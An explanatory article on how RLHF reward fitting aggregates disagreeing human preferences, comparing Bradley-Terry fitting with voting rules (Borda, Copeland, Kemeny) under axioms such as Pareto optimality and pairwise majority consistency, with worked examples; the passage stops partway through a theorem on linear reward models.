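# Axioms for aggregating human preferences in RLHF: pairwise majority consistency, Pareto optimality and Copeland-style rules

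## How fitting a reward model aggregates votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgements of their output. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers fit a numerical score, called the reward, to those choices, then train the system further to produce responses with a high reward. The method suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact.

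The people who compare responses often disagree, but a single reward function has to serve them all. Fitting it therefore resolves their disagreements, as a voting rule does. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, assesses voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Researchers have begun to apply these axioms to reward models and have found that the standard fitting method can rank a response below one that everyone liked less.

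In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes its role as handling style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people may well differ on those for good reasons.

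### From comparisons to a reward

Each item of preference data holds a prompt, a response that somebody preferred and a response that they rejected. The somebody is usually a human annotator, though *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that a carefully prompted language model may supply the labels instead, or as well. To turn such choices into numbers, developers most often use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives every response a reward r and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two rewards:

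P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal rewards give each response an even chance. A lead of 2 gives the leader about 88%.

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product of the choices' probabilities. Each comparison adds ln(1 + e^x) to the loss, where x is the loser's reward minus the winner's. It adds 0.69 if the rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner's is higher by 2, and 2.13 if the loser's is higher by 2. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change it.

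Suppose that a hundred people compare responses a and b, and seventy pick a. The loss is smallest when r(a) exceeds r(b) by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If all hundred had picked a, the loss would have kept falling however wide the gap became. The thirty votes for b affect the reward only by limiting the gap to about 0.85.

The last step of the pipeline can magnify such a gap. This step trains the model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). The constant β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the penalty. With β at 5, the 70–30 split multiplies the odds of a against b by about 69.

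### Noise around one truth, or a real difference in values

Two different groups of people could have produced those hundred choices. In one, everybody slightly prefers a, and each person picks the wrong response three times in ten through haste or inattention. In the other, seventy people firmly prefer a, thirty firmly prefer b, and nobody makes a mistake. The counts are the same, so the loss and the fitted gap are the same too. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that, with one comparison from each person, a wholly indifferent population produces the same data as one split evenly between strong and opposite views.

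If everyone shares the same weak preference, fitting a reward model is estimation, because errors tend to cancel and more data bring the estimate closer to that preference. If people really disagree, more data only give a more precise measure of the disagreement, and fitting a single reward means aggregating their preferences in a way that favours some people's values over others'.

The usual account of RLHF takes the estimation view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the standard pipeline: each person has a preference over the responses, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, link the estimation view to well-established work on voting that treats people's preferences as noisy estimates of a common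 truth. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the view has worked well in practice on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

It fits the other tasks badly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on language-processing research that traces disagreement among annotators to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values as well as to error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels depend on instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Real data surely contain both error and sincere disagreement, but comparison counts alone do not show the proportions, and the loss treats both the same way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that pooling many evaluators' comparisons yields a score that reflects an aggregation rule rather than a neutral "human preference",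 and that the rule depends on how developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose.

When there is no common truth, we can't judge a reward function by its distance from the truth, so we need another standard. Ge and colleagues propose the axiomatic approach from social choice theory, which rose to prominence with the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s. Researchers using this approach state what a fair or sensible rule must do with people's preferences, then prove that a given rule does it or find a counterexample.

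Preferences can also come from written principles, such as "choose the less harmful answer", which some developers use to compare responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter. They consider this the more natural setting for axioms about agreement, because a few principles will often all support the same response in a pair, which rarely happens with a large group of raters.

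### Profiles, majorities and cycles

In voting terms, the responses (or prompt-response pairs) are the candidates, and the people or principles that judge them are the voters. A profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings or comparisons. The fraction of voters who prefer candidate a to candidate b is written w(a,b), so w(a,b) + w(b,a) = 1 when nobody is undecided. The majority relation gives, for each pair, the candidate that more than half of the voters prefer.

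The voting rules considered here take a profile and return a ranking. Sorting candidates from highest to lowest reward also produces a ranking, so axioms for rankings apply to reward models too. These axioms concern only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them.

The majority relation need not be a ranking. Take three voters and three candidates:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
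|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in the eighteenth century.

No reward function can reproduce a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why with the same two-thirds majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of ln 2, about 0.69. To reproduce the cycle, a would have to lead b by 0.69, b would have to lead c by 0.69, and c would have to lead a by 0.69. These differences sum to 2.08, but for any set of rewards they must sum to zero. If each candidate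 can receive any reward, the best fit in this symmetrical case is a three-way tie.

Rules also differ in how much of the profile they use. In Peter Fishburn's classification, a C1 rule uses only the majority relation, meaning which candidate wins each pair, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1. Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by the number of rivals they beat, is an example. Fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss is not a C1 rule, because the margin affects the result. A 51–49 split on a single pair produces a gap of 0.04, compared with 0.85 for the 70–30 split.

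### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

A reward model has to score responses that no voter has seen, whereas in an ordinary election every candidate appears on the ballot. It can score new responses only through features they share with old ones. Ge and colleagues added this constraint to voting theory in a model they call linear social choice.

Each candidate c has a known feature vector x_c of d numbers. A parameter vector θ assigns one weight to each feature, and the candidate's reward is the inner product ⟨θ, x_c⟩, which is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The features are fixed, so fitting a reward means choosing θ.

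For any pair, a outranks b exactly when ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive. The hyperplane perpendicular to x_a − x_b, where the two candidates tie, splits the d-dimensional space of θ into a half that ranks a above b and a half that ranks b above a. A complete ranking picks one half-space for every pair, and the vectors that produce the ranking are those that lie in all of the chosen half-spaces. The ranking is feasible if at least one such θ exists, since that θ yields it without ties; otherwise, no linear reward can produce it. Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can test whether any given ranking is feasible.

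Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the smallest example of rankings that a linear reward cannot produce. Candidates a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, so a linear reward with weight θ assigns them 0, θ and 2θ. A positive θ gives the ranking c, b, a, and a negative θ gives a, b, c. The other four of the six possible rankings are impossible because b's reward is the average of a's and c's, and so always falls between them. If the feature were the length of an answer, a linear reward could favour long answers or short ones but could never rank the medium one first.

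More features loosen the restriction. If the square of the length is added as a second feature, the three candidates no longer lie on one line, and all six rankings become feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues note that with d features, every ranking is feasible when there are at most d + 1 candidates and their features are in general position, meaning that no accidental alignments occur. With more candidates, some rankings are always infeasible, and the feasible ones soon become a tiny minority. With two features, ten candidates have at most 90 feasible rankings out of 3,628,800. Real reward models use hundreds or thousands of features, but they also score far more responses than that. In Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment on real preference data, 2,000 candidates had 768 features each.

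The linear model has some basis in practice. A typical reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The body of the network converts a prompt and response into a vector, called an embedding, and a new final layer, the head, computes a weighted sum of its entries. If the body is frozen and only the head is trained, the reward is linear in the embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy also give a reason to expect that linear weights could describe the voters. Under the linear representation hypothesis, some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a network's embedding space.

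Developers often do not freeze the body, however. For example, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a recipe that fits a single linear layer as the head while training an adapter (a small set of extra weights) in the body. The feature vectors then change during fitting, so half-spaces drawn for fixed features no longer describe everything the model could do. Halpern and colleagues therefore call the linear model an analytically convenient special case. The linear model also assumes that the features are good. Dong and colleagues point out that two responses with identical embeddings must receive identical rewards, however sharply voters distinguish them.

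Ge and colleagues also assume that each voter's own ranking is feasible, meaning that some linear reward produces it, as if every voter had a private θ and ranked the candidates by it. Any one voter's ranking respects every preference on which all voters agree, so at least one linear reward always respects all the unanimous preferences. If a fitting method violates one of them, it is not because the features made the violation unavoidable.

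Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test the assumption without collecting complete rankings, and that it excludes most of the opinions a voter could hold. In the example of answer length, it rules out anyone who likes medium answers best, which is an ordinary preference. Complete rankings are also an idealisation, since real annotators compare only a few pairs each. Ge and colleagues reply that this idealisation makes their negative results stronger, because the Bradley-Terry loss fails even when it is fitted to every voter's full ranking.

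Even when each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward, there may be no linear reward that produces the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues construct an example with three features and seven candidates. Six candidates sit one unit from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and the seventh sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three voters each put most of their weight on a different feature, say (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each ranks a different candidate first, with a reward of 1, and the seventh candidate second, with 0.325. The seventh candidate therefore beats every rival by at least two votes to one, and the majority relation has no cycles and puts it first. No linear reward can do the same, because one of the six outer candidates always has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, and the seventh candidate's reward, a quarter of the sum of the three weights,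 is always smaller.

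## The axioms defined and told apart

The seventh candidate in that example is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other candidate. Whether a rule must rank such a candidate first depends on the axiom, and RLHF research uses several axioms that sound alike. Below, "a b c" denotes a ballot or ranking from best to worst.

### What each axiom demands

Pareto optimality (PO) requires the output to rank a above b if every voter prefers a to b. Suppose three voters submit the rankings a > b > c, a > c > b and c > a > b. They all prefer a to b but disagree about the other two pairs, so PO allows any ranking with a above b. Ge and colleagues treat PO as a basic requirement because every standard voting method meets it in ordinary elections.

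Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to output a profile's PMC ranking whenever one exists. A PMC ranking is one that, for every pair of candidates a and b, places a above b exactly when more than half of the voters prefer a to b. With the ballots a b c, b a c and a c b, candidate a beats b by two votes to one, b beats c by two to one, and everyone prefers a to c, so the rule must output a b c. Pareto optimality (PO) would require only that a rank above c.

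Condorcet consistency constrains only first place. If there is a Condorcet winner, the output must rank it first. For example, suppose two of five voters submit b a c, two submit c a b and one submits a b c. Candidate a beats each of b and c by three votes to two, so it must come first, even though only one voter ranks it first.

Majority consistency also concerns first place, but it depends on the voters' first choices. If more than half of the voters rank a first, the output must rank a first too. The axiom does not apply to the five ballots above, because no candidate there has more than two first places. If three voters submit a b c and two submit b c a, it does apply, and a must come first.

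Winner monotonicity compares a rule's outputs before and after ballots change. If a comes first and some voters then move a up their ballots, a must stay first. A rule that ranks candidates by their number of second places violates this axiom. Suppose two voters rank the candidates b a c, two rank them c a b and one ranks them a b c. Candidate a wins with four second places. If those four voters move a to the top, every voter ranks a first, but a has no second places left and drops to last.

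Ranking separability, or separability for short, requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the two groups combined. Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, can violate this axiom. Suppose the first group has five voters, with two ballots of b a c, two of c b a and one of a c b. Then b beats a by 4–1, a beats c by 3–2 and c beats b by 3–2. Each candidate has one win, so if the rule breaks ties alphabetically, it outputs a b c. The second group has two ballots of a b c and one of b a c, which again gives a b c. But among all eight voters, b beats both a and c by 5–3, and the output becomes b a c. Copeland's rule ignores margins within each group, but the large margin against a in the first group still counts when the groups merge.

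That example relies on a tie for first place, but Ge and colleagues give one without such a tie, using seven candidates and groups of five and three voters. Candidate a leads b by five wins to four in one group and by six to five in the other, but b leads a by six to five when the groups merge.

### How the axioms relate

A profile has at most one PMC ranking, because the majorities fix the order of every pair. It has none if the majorities form a cycle or if the voters split evenly on some pair. The top candidate in a PMC ranking beats every other candidate, so it is a Condorcet winner. If we remove it, the next candidate is the Condorcet winner among those that remain, and so on down the ranking.

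It is tempting to conclude that Condorcet consistency is just the part of PMC that concerns first place. Nasipuri and colleagues do call it a weaker version of PMC. But a Condorcet winner can exist when a PMC ranking does not, and their own Lemma 1 relies on a profile of this kind:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a | b | c |
| 2 | d | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b | d |

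Candidate d beats each of the others by two votes to one. But a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so there is no PMC ranking and PMC does not constrain the output. PO does not constrain it either, because the voters do not all agree on any pair. Suppose a rule outputs the PMC ranking when there is one and otherwise copies the third voter's ballot. It satisfies both PMC and PO on every profile, yet here it ranks d last, although two of the three voters rank d first. So PMC and PO together do not guarantee even majority consistency.

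Condorcet consistency does not imply PMC either. With the ballots a b c, b a c and a c b, the output a c b puts the Condorcet winner first, as Condorcet consistency requires. It also respects the one unanimous preference, for a over c. But it ranks c above b, though a majority prefers b, so it violates PMC.

PMC and Condorcet consistency are therefore independent. Nasipuri and colleagues' description is right only for profiles that have a PMC ranking, where PMC puts the Condorcet winner first and also fixes every other position. Condorcet consistency applies to more profiles but requires only that the Condorcet winner be ranked first.

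Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, because if more than half of the voters rank a first, a majority prefers a to every rival, so a is the Condorcet winner. The converse is false. Plurality rule, which ranks candidates by their number of first places, satisfies majority consistency but not Condorcet consistency. For example, with two ballots of b a c, two of c a b and one of a b c, it ranks a last even though a is the Condorcet winner.

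PMC does not imply PO. Suppose three voters submit the rankings a b c d, b c d a and c d a b. All of them prefer c to d, but the majority preferences among a, b and c form a cycle, so no PMC ranking exists and a rule can rank d above c, violating PO, without violating PMC. If a profile has a PMC ranking, that ranking respects every unanimous preference, since a unanimous vote is also a majority.

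Ge and colleagues point out that a C1 rule, which uses only the majority relation, would automatically satisfy PMC if it satisfied PO. For example, the ballots a b c, b a c and a c b produce the same majority relation as three identical ballots of a b c, so a C1 rule must give both profiles the same output. PO requires the output a b c for the identical ballots, so the rule must also output a b c for the first profile. The same argument works for any PMC ranking that the voters could all have submitted, which in the linear setting means any feasible one.

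If every ranking is allowed, a similar argument shows that any C1 rule satisfying PO is Condorcet consistent. Take any profile with a Condorcet winner and move that candidate to the top of every ballot. The majority relation does not change, since the candidate already beat every other candidate and the others keep their order. PO now requires the candidate to be ranked first, so a C1 rule must also rank it first in the original profile. In the profile from Lemma 1, this would mean changing the third ballot to d c a b. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear C1 rule satisfies PO, so neither argument helps with linear rewards.

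### How the wording changes what counts as a failure

The papers on RLHF do not all use the same definitions. Ge and colleagues require a linear rule to output the PMC ranking only if that ranking is feasible, meaning that some linear reward can produce it. They give an example with seven candidates in which no linear reward can put the Condorcet winner first, so the PMC ranking is not feasible.

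Hollender and Kraiczy's main definition omits this feasibility condition and requires the rule to output a reward function that produces the PMC ordering whenever one exists. Taken literally, the definition excludes every linear rule, because all of them fail on the seven candidates. Their main counterexample to PMC does not depend on the omission. In it, voters with identical preferences hold more than half of the votes, so their ranking is the PMC ranking, and a linear reward can produce it. A rule that outputs any other ranking therefore fails under either definition. For a later result about linear rewards, they require a PMC output only when some parameter vector can provide one, which is roughly equivalent to the feasibility condition.

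Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, define Condorcet consistency without any feasibility condition. This works for the unrestricted rewards they study, but in the linear setting every rule would again fail on the seven candidates. Majority consistency doesn't need the condition, because a candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters is on top of at least one submitted ballot, and Ge and colleagues assume that every ballot is feasible. This may be why they test their own linear rule for majority consistency instead of Condorcet consistency.

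Definitions also differ on missing comparisons. Suppose only two of five voters compare a and b, and both choose a. Hollender and Kraiczy apply PO only to pairs that every voter has compared, and they count majorities out of all the voters. Two votes out of five are neither unanimous nor a majority, so the rule need not rank a above b. Xiao and colleagues count only the comparisons that exist. By their definition the preference is unanimous, and a rule that ranks b above a violates PO.

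Xiao and colleagues' version of PO is very demanding when data are sparse, because if a pair has only one label, that label counts as a unanimous vote. They also allow one annotator's choices to form a cycle. Suppose that an annotator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and nobody else compares these responses. PO then requires a ranking that follows all three preferences, which is impossible. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three responses the same reward. Xiao and colleagues list this as a violation of PO, while noting that no method can satisfy the axiom in general when individual preferences are cyclic. In their appendix, they instead call PO "not well defined" for such data. The appendix's description is better, because every possible rule fails in this case and so the failure is not evidence against this particular loss.

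The definitions also differ when voters split evenly on a pair. Suppose four voters submit the rankings a b c, b a c, b a c and c a b. They split two to two on a and b, but prefer each of them to c by three to one. Under Ge and colleagues' definition, no PMC ranking exists because neither a nor b has a majority over the other, so PMC would allow a rule to put c first. Nasipuri and colleagues require the reward to follow every strict majority as long as the majorities contain no cycle, so c must come last.

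### What three classical rules satisfy

Copeland's rule and two other classical rules, Borda's and Kemeny's, show how the axioms combine when every ranking is allowed. Borda's rule ranks each candidate a by its Borda score, the sum of w(a,b) over all rivals b. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that minimises the total number of disagreements with voters, counting one each time the ranking reverses a voter's preference between two candidates. Ge and colleagues note that finding this ranking is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm finds it quickly in every large election.

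The rules can disagree with as few as five voters. If three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, the Borda scores are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c, so Borda's rule outputs b a c. Three of the five voters rank a first, so Borda's rule fails majority consistency and therefore Condorcet consistency. It also fails PMC, since the PMC ranking is a b c. Copeland's rule outputs a b c, with two wins for a and one for b. The Kemeny rule also outputs a b c, because that ranking reverses four individual preferences while b a c reverses five.

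Borda's rule satisfies the other three axioms. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, *a* beats at least one more candidate than *b* on every ballot, and so has the higher score. Moving *a* up on a ballot raises its score without raising any other candidate's. When two groups merge, their scores add, so a candidate that leads a rival in both groups still leads.

Copeland's rule satisfies PO because, if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats every candidate that b beats. Xiao and colleagues conclude that b never ranks above a, though the two could tie. Nasipuri and colleagues add that a also beats b, so a has at least one more win than b. A Condorcet winner has the most wins possible, and no other candidate can match it. If there is a PMC ranking, each candidate has exactly one more win than the candidate below it, so the rule reproduces that ranking. Moving the leader up a ballot can only add to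 its wins or take wins from its rivals. Of the six axioms, Copeland's rule fails only separability.

The Kemeny rule satisfies all six. A PMC ranking sides with the majority on every pair, so any other ranking reverses more preferences. Moving a Condorcet winner to the top of a ranking reduces the number of reversals, so the ranking with the fewest must have it there. For PO, suppose everyone prefers a to b but a ranking has b above a. Swapping the two removes the reversals on that pair. It cannot increase the total on pairs involving the candidates between them, because every voter who prefers b to such a candidate also prefers a to it. Moving the top-ranked candidate up a voter's ballot reduces the current ranking's reversals at least as much as any other ranking's, so the current ranking remains best. When two groups merge, their reversals add up, so a ranking that is best for both is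 also best for the merged group.

The table assumes that each rule breaks ties by a fixed order.

| Axiom | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winner monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking separability | Yes | No | Yes |

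## Why the Bradley-Terry loss ranks by Borda score

If each candidate may receive any reward and every pair counts equally, the rewards that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss rank the candidates by Borda score. In this idealised case, standard reward modelling therefore satisfies PO but fails PMC, as the table shows for Borda.

### The proof

Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that the model's chance that a beats b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). If we know w(a,b) for every pair, the pair a and b adds this much to the loss:

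w(a,b) ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) + w(b,a) ln(1 + e^(r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose r(a) varies while all other rewards stay fixed. The slope of ln(1 + e^x) is σ(x), so the first term changes at the rate −w(a,b) σ(r(b) − r(a)) and the second at the rate w(b,a) σ(r(a) − r(b)). Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) and w(b,a) = 1 − w(a,b), these rates add up to σ(r(a) − r(b)) − w(a,b), which is the model's predicted share of votes for a against b minus the actual share.

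At a finite minimum the total slope in r(a) is zero. Adding up over all of a's rivals gives the first-order condition:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b w(a,b) = Borda score of a

The fit may therefore be wrong about every single pair, but it must give each candidate the right total.

We still need to show that a higher total means a higher reward. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all candidates c. At t = r(a), a's own term is σ(0) = 1/2, so f(r(a)) equals a's Borda score plus 1/2. The function f is the same for every candidate, and it is strictly increasing because each of its terms is. So r(a) > r(b) exactly when a has the higher Borda score, and equal scores give equal rewards.

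The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the modern theorem, which needs no such assumption. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF as part of a study of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison or what instructions they had.

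### What the proof requires

The loss must have a finite minimiser. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that it has none exactly when some group of candidates has won at least one comparison against the rest and lost none, because raising that whole group's rewards then always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee a minimum by adding a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The proof still works because the penalty only adds an increasing term, λt, to f.

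The proof also requires that each candidate's reward can change independently, since it varies r(a) while holding every other reward fixed. A linear reward does not allow this, because changing one weight in θ changes the rewards of many candidates at once.

The last requirement concerns how often each pair appears in the data. If developers draw both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, the theorem holds with a weighted Borda score, which is the chance that a random voter prefers the response to a random rival from that distribution. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda order, but other weights can give a different one, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three responses. One group likes the first response best, the other likes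 the second best, and both put the third in the middle. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, the second outranks the first. At 4%, the first outranks the second, even though everyone's preferences are the same as before. Near-duplicate responses can shift the ranking in the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation where the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. An option at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average value therefore keeps rising with the number, but the Borda score, averaged over rivals, falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold because the risky options lose to all the safe ones half the time. The fitted rewards followed the Borda score closely and diverged from the average value.

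### Five voters, worked through

In the earlier profile, where three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, the PMC ranking is a b c. Borda's rule instead puts b first, with scores of 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c.

The points version of Borda's rule, which gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, produces the same order. The totals are 6, 7 and 2, which are the same scores multiplied by five. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* notes that the pairwise and points versions always agree, up to a change of scale and starting point.

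If we fix a's reward at 0, solving the first-order conditions gives rewards of about 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c, so the fitted model ranks b first.

| Pair | Share of voters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

Each predicted win rate is off by about 18 percentage points, but each candidate's total is right. Candidate a's actual win rates sum to 60 + 60 = 120, and its predicted rates sum to 42 + 78 = 120. Candidate b's actual rates sum to 40 + 100 = 140, and its predicted rates sum to 58 + 82 = 140.

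The unanimous vote for b over c causes the reversal. Widening the gap between the rewards of b and c always lowers the loss on that pair, but the loss from the two voters who prefer c to a grows as c's reward falls further below a's. The total loss is therefore lowest when b's reward is above a's. The difference is small: the minimum loss per voter is 1.679, compared with 1.694 when a's reward must be at least as high as b's.

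### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Noothigattu and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that fits of this kind can override a majority. They allowed any number of comparisons per pair and covered a large class of models, including Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed noise. They found that these fits satisfy versions of PO and monotonicity but violate PMC and separability.

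The Pareto optimality (PO) condition has to work even when some pairs have few comparisons. Suppose a beat b a hundred times, b beat c once and c beat a once. If the reward had to respect every unanimous pair, all three would tie, despite the hundred votes for a over b. The condition therefore requires a to rank at least as high as b only when a beats b more often than it loses to b, and also has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other candidate. The best fit satisfies this condition, because if a fit ranked such an a below b, swapping their rewards would make the data more probable.

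Ge and colleagues give a counterexample for PMC in which a beats b by 3–2, a beats c by 3–2 and b beats c by 10–1. The Bradley-Terry rewards for a, b and c are 0, 0.316 and −1.256, so b again ranks first even though a majority prefers a to b. The three pairs have five, five and eleven comparisons, and Ge and colleagues remark that the PMC result depends strongly on such differences in the number of comparisons.

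The PMC violation here does not depend on the unequal counts. If every pair had equal weight and the same win shares, b would still lead, with a Borda score of 1.31 to a's 1.2. If b had instead beaten c by only 4–1, so that every pair had five comparisons, a and b would tie on both Borda score and fitted reward, and any stronger result for b would put it ahead. The five-voter profile also breaks PMC, and all its pairs have equal counts.

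Noothigattu and colleagues also drew win shares at random for three candidates, with each majority's share uniform between 50% and 100% and the majorities always agreeing with the ranking a, b, c. The Bradley-Terry fit failed PMC in 16.6% of cases, and Borda scores alone account for that figure. If a majority's excess is its share minus one half, b overtakes a when b's excess over c is larger than a's excess over c plus twice a's excess over b, which happens with probability 1/12. Candidate c overtakes b in a mirror-image set of cases, also with probability 1/12. The two cannot happen together, so the total probability is 1/6, or about 16.7%. Real annotators do not produce uniformly random shares, so this result describes the rule and does not estimate how often reward models fail.

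Unequal comparison counts can also change the ranking on their own. Suppose a beats b 6–4, a beats c 60–40 and b beats c 70–30. The majority order and the Borda order computed from win shares are both a, b, c. But the fitted rewards for a, b and c are about 0, 0.29 and −0.48, which puts b first. Because a and b were compared directly only 10 times, their fitted rewards depend mostly on their results against c, and b did better there.

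The effect of comparison counts is clearest for separability. In the counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues, each of two datasets has no comparisons for one pair. Candidate a ranks above c in each dataset but below c once they are merged. If every pair within each dataset had the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit would rank by Borda score, and because Borda scores add across datasets, a would stay above c after the merge. Balanced data collection would therefore restore separability, but not PMC.

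### From the reward to the trained model

In the ideal solution, reinforcement learning multiplies the language model's old probability for each response by e^(βr), up to a common factor, so the ratio of new to old probability rises with the Borda score. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

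If β is 5 and the original model gives the three candidates equal chances, the model trained on the five-voter rewards produces b about 82% of the time, a about 18% and c almost never. It produces b more than four times as often as a, even though three of the five voters prefer a to b.

The theorem is about the ratio, however, and the original model still matters. If it gave *a* a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, *a* would remain the most common answer at 80%, while *b* would rise from 5% to 20%. The rivals can also change over time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's point that the model changes as developers collect data, unlike a list of candidates in an election. If new comparisons use the new model's responses, each response is compared with different rivals and its Borda score can change.

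### What Borda favours, and the objections

In the five-voter profile, three voters rank a first and two rank it last, while nobody ranks b below second. Borda's rule picks b. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and say it pushes polarising responses down. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, though the classic complaint about the rule is that it rewards blandness.

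Shirali and colleagues call the problem "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda score. The example is limited as a case against Borda in particular. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either rival, so the fitted reward is nearly flat. They are also the Condorcet winner because they beat both rivals, so a majority rule would choose them too.

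Comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking, which compresses extreme likes and dislikes. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' choices would hide the information from the few who badly need it. With two options, Borda's rule is a majority vote, so this objection also applies to majority rule. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

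Defenders of majority rule object instead to b winning even though most voters put a first. This dispute is old in voting theory. The mathematician Donald Saari has championed the Borda count, and *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against his arguments.

Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the three voters who like a best pretend to rank b last, submitting a c b. The Borda scores become 1.2 for a, 1.0 for c and 0.8 for b. Their favourite now comes first, but the fitted reward ranks c above b, although all five voters actually prefer b to c.

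## Why linear reward models can reverse a unanimous preference

Fitting rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss preserves unanimous preferences when each response can receive any reward, but not always when the reward must be linear. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted with this loss can rank response B above response A even when every voter prefers A.

### What the theorem says

Their Theorem 3.1 covers rules that choose θ by minimising a total loss. Each time a voter prefers a to b, the total grows by ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), where ℓ is some fixed loss function. The theorem puts two conditions on ℓ:

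- It must fall below ℓ(0) somewhere.
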